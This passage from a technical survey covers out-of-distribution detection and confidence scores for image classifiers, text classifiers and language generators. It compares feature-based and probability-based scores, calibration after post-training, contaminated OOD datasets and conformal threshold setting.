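Collapse describes only the training features, and OOD features need not lie in the empty directions. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When projected onto the ID subspace, training features kept 98.1% of their length on average, near-OOD features 95.3%, and far-OOD features 94.9%. A subspace detector for this network therefore has to work with a difference of about three percentage points. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on test images, so new ID images are likely to keep less than 98.1%, which would make the difference smaller.

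Making the classes tighter does not reliably improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) added a loss that pulls features towards the centre of their class, and detection got worse. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found something similar on CIFAR-100 in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their baseline network, trained with outlier exposure, had an FPR95 of 37.8%. Adding a clustering loss raised this to 39.9%. Adding a loss that separates outlier features from ID features instead lowered it to 33.3%, and using both losses lowered it to 29.5%. The clustering loss acts only on ID features, so it gives little control over where the OOD features go.

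### Three scores that combine features and weights

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared subspace scores with many others, including three that use both the features and the classifier's weights. In all three, a higher value means a more familiar input.

CTM, or class typical matching, is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weights:

CTM(x) = maxₖ cos(wₖ, h)

The original method uses class means, and this study uses a variant with weights instead. After complete collapse the two would be the same.

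fDBD, the fast decision boundary detector, measures how far the features are from the boundaries between the predicted class ŷ and each other class c. The distance to one boundary is

D_c = |(w_ŷ − w_c)·h + (b_ŷ − b_c)| / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖

and the score is the average of D_c over the other classes, divided by the distance from h to the mean of the training features.

NNGuide multiplies the energy score E of an input by a factor computed from its nearest training images:

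NNGuide(x) = E(x) × average of E(xᵢ) cos(h, hᵢ)

The average covers the k stored training images with the largest products. An OOD image with a high energy score can still get a low result if its features point away from those of confident training images.

### Which scores win on which networks

The study tested 22 scores. Eleven of them, such as MSP, the maximum logit, energy and GEN, use logits or probabilities. The other eleven, such as the Mahalanobis distance, ViM, PCA error and the three scores above, use features. The classifiers were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Each was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet.

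Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their similarity to the training set in CLIP's features. They left misclassified ID images out of the OOD comparisons, so MSP was not penalized for giving those images low confidence. Their measure, AUGRC, averages the rate of accepted errors over all thresholds. For each setting, they identified the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these top groups.

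| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No single family: PCA error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, maximum logit, normalised Mahalanobis |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

Kernel PCA error is the reconstruction error after a non-linear transformation of the normalised features, which lets the detector fit a curved region instead of a flat one. pNML estimates how easily retraining the last layer on the new image could change the image's predicted label. It tends to be large when the features lie outside the main training subspace, so it also depends partly on the residual.

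Scores based on probabilities were best at detecting misclassifications on both kinds of network, as Krumpl and colleagues and Averly and Chao also found. On VGG-13, the best scores for OOD detection shifted from those based on logits to those based on angles and boundaries as the OOD images became less like the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this shift to feature length. CTM ignores feature length, so an OOD image with unusually long features can look in-distribution under the energy score but not under CTM. This explanation fits the rankings, but they describe it as exploratory.

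The transformers' weights matched the centred class means less closely than VGG-13's did. Converted to a cosine, the study's measure of this match is between 0.94 and 0.98 for VGG-13 and between 0.37 and 0.57 for the transformers. A score that compares features with weights provides little information when the weights point so far from the class means. PCA and ViM find the subspace directly from the training features, which may be why they do better on the transformers.

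In transformers, the residual also contains information about individual classes. *CORE* (2026) compared the direction of each input's residual with that of the average residual for its predicted class. On two transformers, the average cosine similarity was 0.27 and 0.33 higher for ID images than for OOD images. On convolutional networks, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.09. ViM uses only the residual's length, so it misses this information.

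Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments support the same conclusion. They filtered the features by projecting each vector onto a subspace before computing the scores. On convolutional networks, using one subspace for all classes worked best, improving the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of them. On transformers, using the subspace of the predicted class gave the largest gains. Scores still need to be compared after filtering, because the Mahalanobis distance did not reach the top group on convolutional networks even with this improvement.

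A score's absence from the table is weak evidence against it, because the tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons. With a correction, every top group would stay the same or gain members. The rankings also come from small images. On 47 ImageNet networks, the normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, although it rarely reached the top group on the smaller datasets.

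### Choosing a detector from collapse measurements

These patterns suggest that a team could choose a detector by measuring the network's geometry, without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with eight measurements of neural collapse, all made on training data. The measurements include how much the class means vary in length, how evenly the means and weights are spread out, how much variation there is within classes, and how closely the weights match the means.

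For each of the 22 scores, they fitted a logistic regression that uses the eight measurements to predict whether the score belongs in the top group. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them unchanged to 56 ResNet-18 networks. This gave a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. They judged each shortlist by its regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the list and the best of all 22. The table compares the shortlists' regret with that of always using CTM, the best fixed choice, and that of a random shortlist of the same size.

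| OOD group | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cut regret by 55%, 75% and 80% relative to CTM. But a random shortlist achieved more than half of each reduction, because the best of eight scores usually beats any one score chosen in advance. Compared with the random shortlist, the one predicted from the collapse measurements cut regret by about 36% for near-OOD and mid-OOD images and by 65% for far-OOD images. An operator still has to pick one of the shortlist's eight scores, which requires OOD examples or another rule.

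The method did not carry over to other kinds of network. The predicted shortlist did no better than a random one on the 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers. Fitting the regressions on transformers trained on other datasets did not solve the problem for transformers. The method also failed for far-OOD images on classifiers built from self-supervised features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that collapse measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks.

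The method is also hard to apply when a team has only one network, because it rescales each measurement by its average and spread over a pool of networks with the same architecture.

Collapse measurements correlated with detector rankings in every group of networks, and the correlation held after controlling for accuracy on ID data. A team can use these measurements to understand a surprising result, such as by checking whether CTM did badly because the weights and class means are poorly aligned, but they cannot yet replace testing the candidates.

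### Training that helps one score and breaks another

Wu and colleagues' separation loss deliberately creates the situation in the opening example. For each auxiliary outlier image, it penalises the average size of the cosine between the image's features and the weights of each class:

L = (1/K) Σₖ |cos(h, wₖ)|

The loss is zero when the features are perpendicular to every weight vector, so minimizing it moves outliers into directions the classifier ignores. An outlier's features, such as (0, 0, 4), then give no evidence for any class, so its confidence is low. The method needs more features than classes to have room for the outliers. Its improvement over outlier exposure shrank from eight points to two on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the network had only 64 features.

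Abrahao reimplemented the method on a ResNet-18 and tested other scores on the result. The table gives near-OOD AUROC.

| Network | MSP | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 88.03% | 90.64% |
| CIFAR-10, separation loss | 93.75% | 14.38% |
| CIFAR-100, separation loss | 87.86% | 19.84% |

MSP works well on the retrained networks, while the nearest-neighbour score does far worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, OOD features kept only 7.3% of their squared length in the classifier's subspace, compared with 65.3% after ordinary training.

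Abrahao explains the failure with a theorem. If an ID feature vector lies in the classifier's subspace and an OOD vector is perpendicular to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

distance² = ‖h_ID‖² + ‖h_OOD‖²

For example, (0, 0, 4) is 5 units from both (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so the distance no longer depends on the ID vector's class.

A nearest-neighbour detector can still work despite this. If the classes are tight, a familiar image is much closer than 5 units to its neighbours, and detection is nearly perfect. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome depends on how tightly the ID features cluster. An AUROC of 14.38% means that in about 86% of pairs the familiar image was farther from its neighbours than the OOD image was from its own, so the distances still separated the two groups, but in the wrong order.

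The published measurements make this reversal hard to explain. In the retrained CIFAR-10 network, ID features have an average length of 4.51 and keep 60.7% of their squared length in the classifier's subspace, so the part inside it is typically about 3.5 units long. For OOD features, that part is about 1 unit long. A typical OOD vector is therefore at least 2.5 units from a typical ID vector, and the reversal would require ID images to be even farther than that from their own neighbours. It also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' measurements of their own network, where ID features were on average 0.69 from the weights of their predicted class and OOD features were 1.16 away. A difference in training or evaluation code could be responsible, so the 14.38% figure needs to be reproduced independently before anyone treats it as a general property of the method.

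A network retrained for one score may not suit another. In Abrahao's retrained network, projection onto the classifier's subspace would easily separate ID and OOD features, since ID features keep 60.7% of their squared length there and OOD features keep 7.3%. But a nearest-neighbour monitor already in place would have failed after the retraining.

Abrahao's own training method, GEODE, avoids such a failure by keeping OOD features inside the classifier's subspace and making them shorter. It creates artificial outliers by shuffling feature values between training images, then penalises the outliers' length, but allows outliers that point towards a class mean to be longer. On CIFAR-10, all seven scores tested had near-OOD AUROCs between 89.0% and 92.3%, although the nearest-neighbour result was 1.6 points lower than with ordinary training. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, GEODE lowered MSP's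 near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 82.3%.

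## Monitoring language models by confidence or by features

Softmax confidence (MSP) works the same way in a text classifier as in an image classifier, because both choose from a fixed list of classes. A text generator, such as a chatbot or a translation system, has no such list, so its monitor needs another measure of confidence. Feature distances are available for both text classifiers and text generators.

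### Text classifiers

Early evidence on text counts against a general decline in MSP's performance. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in the SST-2 dataset. They then tested MSP on text from five other collections, including newsgroup posts and news translations. The transformers BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on large amounts of text, while the other networks had at most pretrained word vectors. The last column shows the share of SST-2 reviews wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD text.

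| Network | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional, with GloVe | 84.8% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

The pretrained transformers did far better than the rest, but accuracy does not explain all the differences. The LSTM was more accurate than the convolutional network but had a much lower AUROC, and RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT Large but raised more false alarms. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either, because the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on about 3 billion.

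*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compares MSP with a distance score on requests to dialogue assistants. The classifiers assign each request to one of a list of intents, such as asking for the weather, and most of the OOD requests have intents outside that list. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Convolutional, MSP | Convolutional, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
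|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 94.1% | 95.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| ROSTD | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 93.7% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

Both scores were higher on RoBERTa for every dataset. The Mahalanobis distance was at most 2.3 points ahead of MSP on RoBERTa, although its FPR95 on CLINC150 was 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for MSP. It still made mistakes on closely related intents. For example, it accepted a request to read a friend's text message because the assistant had an intent for sending one.

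Podolskiy and colleagues credited fine-tuning with arranging the features in a way that suits the Mahalanobis distance. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested RoBERTa with and without it, using newsgroup posts as ID data and seven other text collections as OOD data. With the original pretrained features, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.0% on one collection and 100.0% on the other six. After fine-tuning with the usual cross-entropy loss, its AUROC was between 94.5% and 98.1%.

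Pretrained features detected new classes less well than fine-tuned ones when those classes came from the same source as the training data. Uppaal and colleagues split one news site's topics into known and new classes. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.0% to 87.7%, and that of nearest neighbours from 81.6% to 92.5%. The pretrained network had placed each kind of text in its own cluster, with little separation between topics within it. Fine-tuning separated the topics, but it also moved text from other sources into the gaps between them.

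Uppaal and colleagues also tracked detection during fine-tuning. The table gives results after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after ten.

| ID and OOD text | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and sentence pairs (RTE) | 79.1% → 85.8% | 75.7% → 83.3% | 96.1% → 94.5% |
| IMDB film reviews and SST-2 film reviews | 93.8% → 93.9% | 69.9% → 78.1% | 95.1% → 89.3% |
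| Known and new topics on one news site | 74.5% → 89.0% | 73.9% → 84.4% | 82.9% → 88.7% |

MSP improved in all three tests. The Mahalanobis distance got worse in two of them but still performed better than MSP throughout. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Seleznova and colleagues found when they compared pretrained and task-only ImageNet networks. MSP's improvement did not always extend to a strict threshold. On the sentence pairs, its FPR95 barely changed, from 68.7% after one epoch to 68.4% after ten.

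The film reviews also show that whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor is meant to catch. With the original features, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 99.6% of SST-2 reviews as unlike IMDB reviews. Yet both datasets have the same two classes, and a RoBERTa classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDB labelled 91.0% of SST-2 correctly. Most of those alarms would therefore be false if the monitor is meant to catch wrong answers.

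A team that wants to detect text from a new source can monitor with an unmodified copy of the pretrained network and classify with the fine-tuned one, which means running two networks on each input. The fine-tuned features are better for detecting new topics within the same source.

### What replaces softmax confidence in a generator

A generator writes one token at a time. At each step it applies softmax to its whole vocabulary, so every token has a probability. The probability of an answer y with T tokens, given the prompt x, is the product

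p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers usually average the logarithms over the tokens and report the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−log p(y | x) / T)

Lower perplexity means higher confidence. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 0.36 to the power −1/3, or about 1.41.

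The probability of a single token is a useful measure of confidence when that token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In longer answers, it mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the example of a model that can name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. If these versions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, no single wording has a probability above 0.4, but the probability of answering Paris is 0.9.

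Measuring confidence by agreement between samples avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues generate 50 answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. This requires 50 times as much generation, plus a method for deciding which answers mean the same thing. A model that makes the same mistake in every sample still gets full confidence.

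An operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence in writing. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the stated confidence is generated text and may not match them. Some developers train models directly on stated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards, rewarding both calibration and correct answers.

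### Why an answer to an unfamiliar prompt can be highly probable

Perplexity measures how probable the answer is given the prompt, not how probable the prompt itself is. In an extreme case, the prompt asks the model to copy a string of random letters. Almost no one has ever sent that exact prompt, but a capable model can still give each letter of the answer a probability near 1. That confidence is justified, but it isn't evidence that the prompt is familiar.

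A language model can also be confident in a useless output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a summariser on BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Once a model has begun a stock phrase, the remaining words are easy to predict. If "All" has a probability of 0.2 and each of the next three words has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.5. A sound four-word summary whose words each have a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so the useless summary appears more trustworthy.

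Many systems add to the problem by searching for a probable answer during generation, because the monitor then measures the perplexity of text already selected for being probable.

### Perplexity compared with distance

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with distances in the same summariser. They averaged the last-layer features over all the tokens in the article, and separately over all the tokens in the summary. They fitted a single Gaussian to each kind of average, since there are no classes to provide separate means. For the relative distance, they fitted a second Gaussian to general web text. The table gives AUROCs.

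| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, article | Mahalanobis, summary | Relative Mahalanobis, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4% | 65.1% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Forum discussions | 80.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity was worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail, where the summariser was usually more confident than on the BBC articles it was trained on. The distances did much better, especially when computed from the summaries. The plain distance needs no web text, so the extra data does not explain most of the distances' lead over perplexity.

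*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same kind of summariser and all the OOD collections except the forum discussions. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 63.8%, and the Mahalanobis distance computed from the articles averaged 88.4%. But the distance computed from summaries reached only 62.7% on CNN and Daily Mail, where Ren and colleagues had reported 94.4%, possibly because Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to summaries written by people, while Hofmann and colleagues used features from the model's own decoder. A team should therefore test both choices of reference text.

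Averaging over tokens can also hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate them. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. Each gives most weight to the tokens whose features best match a direction w, which the method learns from familiar text:

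pooled features = Σₜ aₜhₜ, where aₜ = exp(β w·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(β w·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the feature vector of token t, and β controls how unequal the weights are. When β = 0, every token counts equally, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On the articles, AP-OOD raised the average AUROC from 88.4% to 98.9% and lowered FPR95 from 39.7% to 4.7%.

Translation gives a less consistent picture. For English-to-French systems, the averages over the same eight OOD collections were:

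| Study | Training steps | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2,000,000 | 45.9% | 75.3% |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 100,000 | 72.3% | 71.5% |

The distance performed similarly in the two studies, but perplexity performed far worse in the network with longer training. This would be expected if better training made confidence less useful for detection. However, the studies also used different optimisers and may have generated and scored the translations differently, so the comparison can't show that longer training was the cause. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries. Ren and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation.

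Neither kind of score detected the legal texts in Ren and colleagues' test, where every AUROC was about 51% or lower. These texts shared many words with the training data and the system translated them well, so a monitor for bad translations should accept them.

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. On BBC articles, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative distance. On casual dialogues, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.068. Across all the texts, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. As with images, confidence was better at finding poor outputs on familiar inputs, while distance was better at finding unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that decides whether to show a generated answer should therefore use both.

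### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts the next token, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training often starts with example answers and continues with rewards or comparisons between good and bad answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of how well sample agreement matches accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The models came from four families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and their calibration did not vary with accuracy. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

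The training objectives help explain the difference. Suppose the evidence in a question makes answer A right 60% of the time and answer B right 40% of the time, and the model gives A with probability q. Its average pretraining loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the best model is calibrated. If post-training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is

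0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, so the samples agree completely although the answer is wrong 40% of the time.

Among three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. As with the image-training recipes, calibration depended more on the training objective than on whether the model had improved.

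Reasoning before answering can also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes agreement among a model's sampled answers a calibrated measure of confidence only when the model can predict the distribution of those answers before it starts writing. It may be unable to do so on hard mathematics problems, where the answer can depend on steps it has yet to work out. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when many samples disagreed with it.

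*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives another reason to distrust sample agreement after post-training. The paper measures how closely models follow instructions to produce answers in specified proportions, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. In one run on three model families, the distance averaged 0.16 to 0.22 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.54 for the post-trained ones. If a model favours one answer even when asked to vary, agreement among its samples is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

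The wording of the prompt also affects confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version. Fifty samples from one wording may therefore agree more than samples from several wordings of the same question. An operator can check this by varying the prompt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in the chat format, which may cause some of the miscalibration.

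As with image classifiers, overconfidence harms detection only if it makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with correctness, so their results do not show whether post-training increases that overlap.

### Detecting wrong answers from activations

Recent work on large language models often uses geometric scores to look for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each next-token prediction as a classification and adapts OOD scores to it. The paper reports that these scores detect errors in reasoning tasks well from a single answer, with no extra training.

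In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) collect a text's activations in one layer into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend in different directions. The score is the number of singular values close to the largest. For example, if the singular values are 10, 9 and 3 and the cutoff is 80% of the largest, the score is 2. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that a false statement spreads the activations over more directions because the network represents both the statement and evidence against it. They report that the score is a strong signal of hallucination and needs only one pass through the model.

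These detectors use geometry to find errors, so their success does not show that they can recognise unfamiliar prompts.

### Choosing a reference set

Ren and colleagues knew which articles the summariser was trained on, so they could define what counted as in-distribution. A general chatbot's training data covers a vast range of subjects, and its developer may not disclose it. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to applying OOD detection to large language models, and add that it is hard to find text that is certainly outside such broad data. Post-training makes "in-distribution" more ambiguous, because a prompt may resemble the pretraining text but none of the post-training examples.

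An operator therefore has to choose a reference set. A bank could collect customer questions its assistant is meant to answer, compute their features and flag requests that lie far from them. Uppaal and colleagues similarly defined in-distribution data by the task's dataset rather than by RoBERTa's pretraining text. The reference set can be much smaller than a model's training data, since Ren and colleagues fitted their summarisation Gaussians with 10,000 examples.

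The resulting monitor detects requests outside the assistant's intended use, whether or not the model handles them badly. It would flag a recipe question that the model could answer well. It might accept a question about a fee the bank introduced last week, although the model has no information about the fee. The bank would need a separate check for wrong answers.

A broad reference set also makes a single Gaussian unreliable. Suppose one feature is near −10 for questions about loans and near +10 for questions about lost cards, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 0, so a prompt at 0 gets the smallest possible distance even though it resembles neither topic. The operator can avoid this by fitting a separate mean for each topic or by using nearest neighbours.

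## Testing a monitor, setting its threshold and replacing the network

Whichever score a team chooses, it has to test the monitor on its own network and data before relying on it. The work goes in this order:

1. Hold out ID inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.
2. Collect several kinds of OOD inputs, from close relatives of the training classes to blank images.
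3. Inspect the OOD inputs and remove any that belong to a training class.
4. Measure detection separately against ID inputs that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, because errors and novelty are different targets.
5. Set the threshold from the scores of the held-out ID inputs.
6. Estimate how many alarms the monitor will raise and how many of them will be right.

The held-out inputs have to be new because a monitor rates training inputs as more familiar than other ordinary inputs. A stored training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so a threshold based on training images would flag far too many ordinary new ones. The inputs should also be independent of one another. A thousand scans from ten patients are a poor guide to scans from an eleventh, so a hospital should hold out whole patients.

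### Familiar objects in OOD datasets

The third step is easy to skip, and skipping it has distorted many published results. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) counted how many of 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| OOD dataset | Images showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
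| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

If a share p of an OOD dataset is really ID, and the detector accepts 95% of those images as it does other ID images, then

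measured FPR95 = 0.95p + (1 − p) × true FPR95

A perfect detector would therefore have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places. In the geometry study described earlier, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted an average of 77% of SSB-hard images. By this formula, it would accept about 64% of images from classes that are actually new. This correction is rough because a detector may accept familiar objects less often when they are small or partly hidden.

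Contamination also penalises better networks. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a detection failure. A weaker ResNet-50 passed because it recognised nothing and gave low confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this problem. They inspected all 5,879 of its photographs, which cover 64 new classes. On NINCO, softmax confidence (MSP) accepted fewer OOD images with more accurate networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among networks of similar accuracy, the pretrained ones did better. The networks differ in architecture and training recipe, so the trend does not isolate the effect of accuracy, but it is evidence against the claim that MSP generally gets worse at detecting OOD images as networks improve.

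Many of the specialised detectors barely beat MSP. Only the relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on cosine similarity improved on it fairly consistently. The plain Mahalanobis distance gave the best single result, on a pretrained vision transformer, but often did worse on other networks.

Even that best combination accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. An average over 64 classes does not reveal these failures, so a team should check the results for each class, especially the classes it most needs to detect.

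NINCO includes the 17 synthetic "unit tests" mentioned earlier, among them noise and plain black, white and grey images. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A team can generate its own blank images for such tests in minutes.

### A trained class labelled as new

Contamination is more extreme when the OOD set contains a whole class from the network's own training data, and it again makes the detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026, *Decodable but Not Detectable*) found this mistake while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector measures how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than chance, for memos, which were treated as a new class but were in the network's training data.

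The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as a failure. Balachandran then deleted the memos and retrained the network.

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching parts off | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |

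The team can refit only the detector, leaving out the suspect class, and see whether the AUROC jumps, which takes less compute than retraining the network. Balachandran tried this with 20 deliberately leaked classes or groups of classes in image networks. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour AUROCs was between 25% and 78% with the leaked class in the reference data, and between 81% and 100% without it. The AUROC after refitting is not a fair estimate of how well the monitor will detect new classes, because the network has still learned features for the leaked class. To get a fair estimate, the team has to retrain the network without that class or test on one that was never in the training data.

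A low AUROC alone does not prove a leak. Balachandran's warning rule flags a class that a supervised classifier can separate almost perfectly from the ID data but that the detectors largely miss. Across 24 standard pairings of a trained network with an OOD dataset, the rule produced one warning, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard but has no leak.

### Setting the threshold from familiar inputs

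The team can now choose a false-alarm rate α and find the threshold from held-out ID scores alone. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the rule, which comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction. For scores where higher means more familiar, sort the n held-out scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

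as the threshold. With 999 scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 50. A new ID input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the held-out inputs, so it falls below the 50th lowest held-out score with a probability of 50/1,000, or exactly 5%.

This 5% is an average over all the held-out samples the team might have drawn. One particular sample gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the false-alarm rate that results follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, its standard deviation is

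√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the actual rate across calibration sets is 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out inputs, 0.7 with 999 and 0.2 with 9,999. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the theory with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the false-alarm rates varied almost exactly as predicted.

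A team that must keep its false-alarm rate within a target can choose a lower threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same Beta distribution to find a threshold that does this with a stated probability. With 999 held-out scores, setting the threshold at the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the rate at or below 5% with a probability of at least 90%. The monitor will then accept a few more OOD inputs.

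The threshold calculation assumes that familiar inputs in deployment resemble the held-out ones. If the lighting changes in winter, the false-alarm rate may rise even though the calculation was correct. If the monitor is meant to catch errors, the team should take the quantile over only the correctly classified inputs.

A threshold tuned on OOD examples depends on which examples were used. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tuned a ReAct threshold for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested it on MNIST digits. They measured F1, which is high only if most accepted inputs are correctly classified ID inputs and the monitor accepts most such inputs. The tuned threshold reached an F1 of 24.9, while the best threshold for MNIST would have reached 30.3.

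### How many alarms will be right

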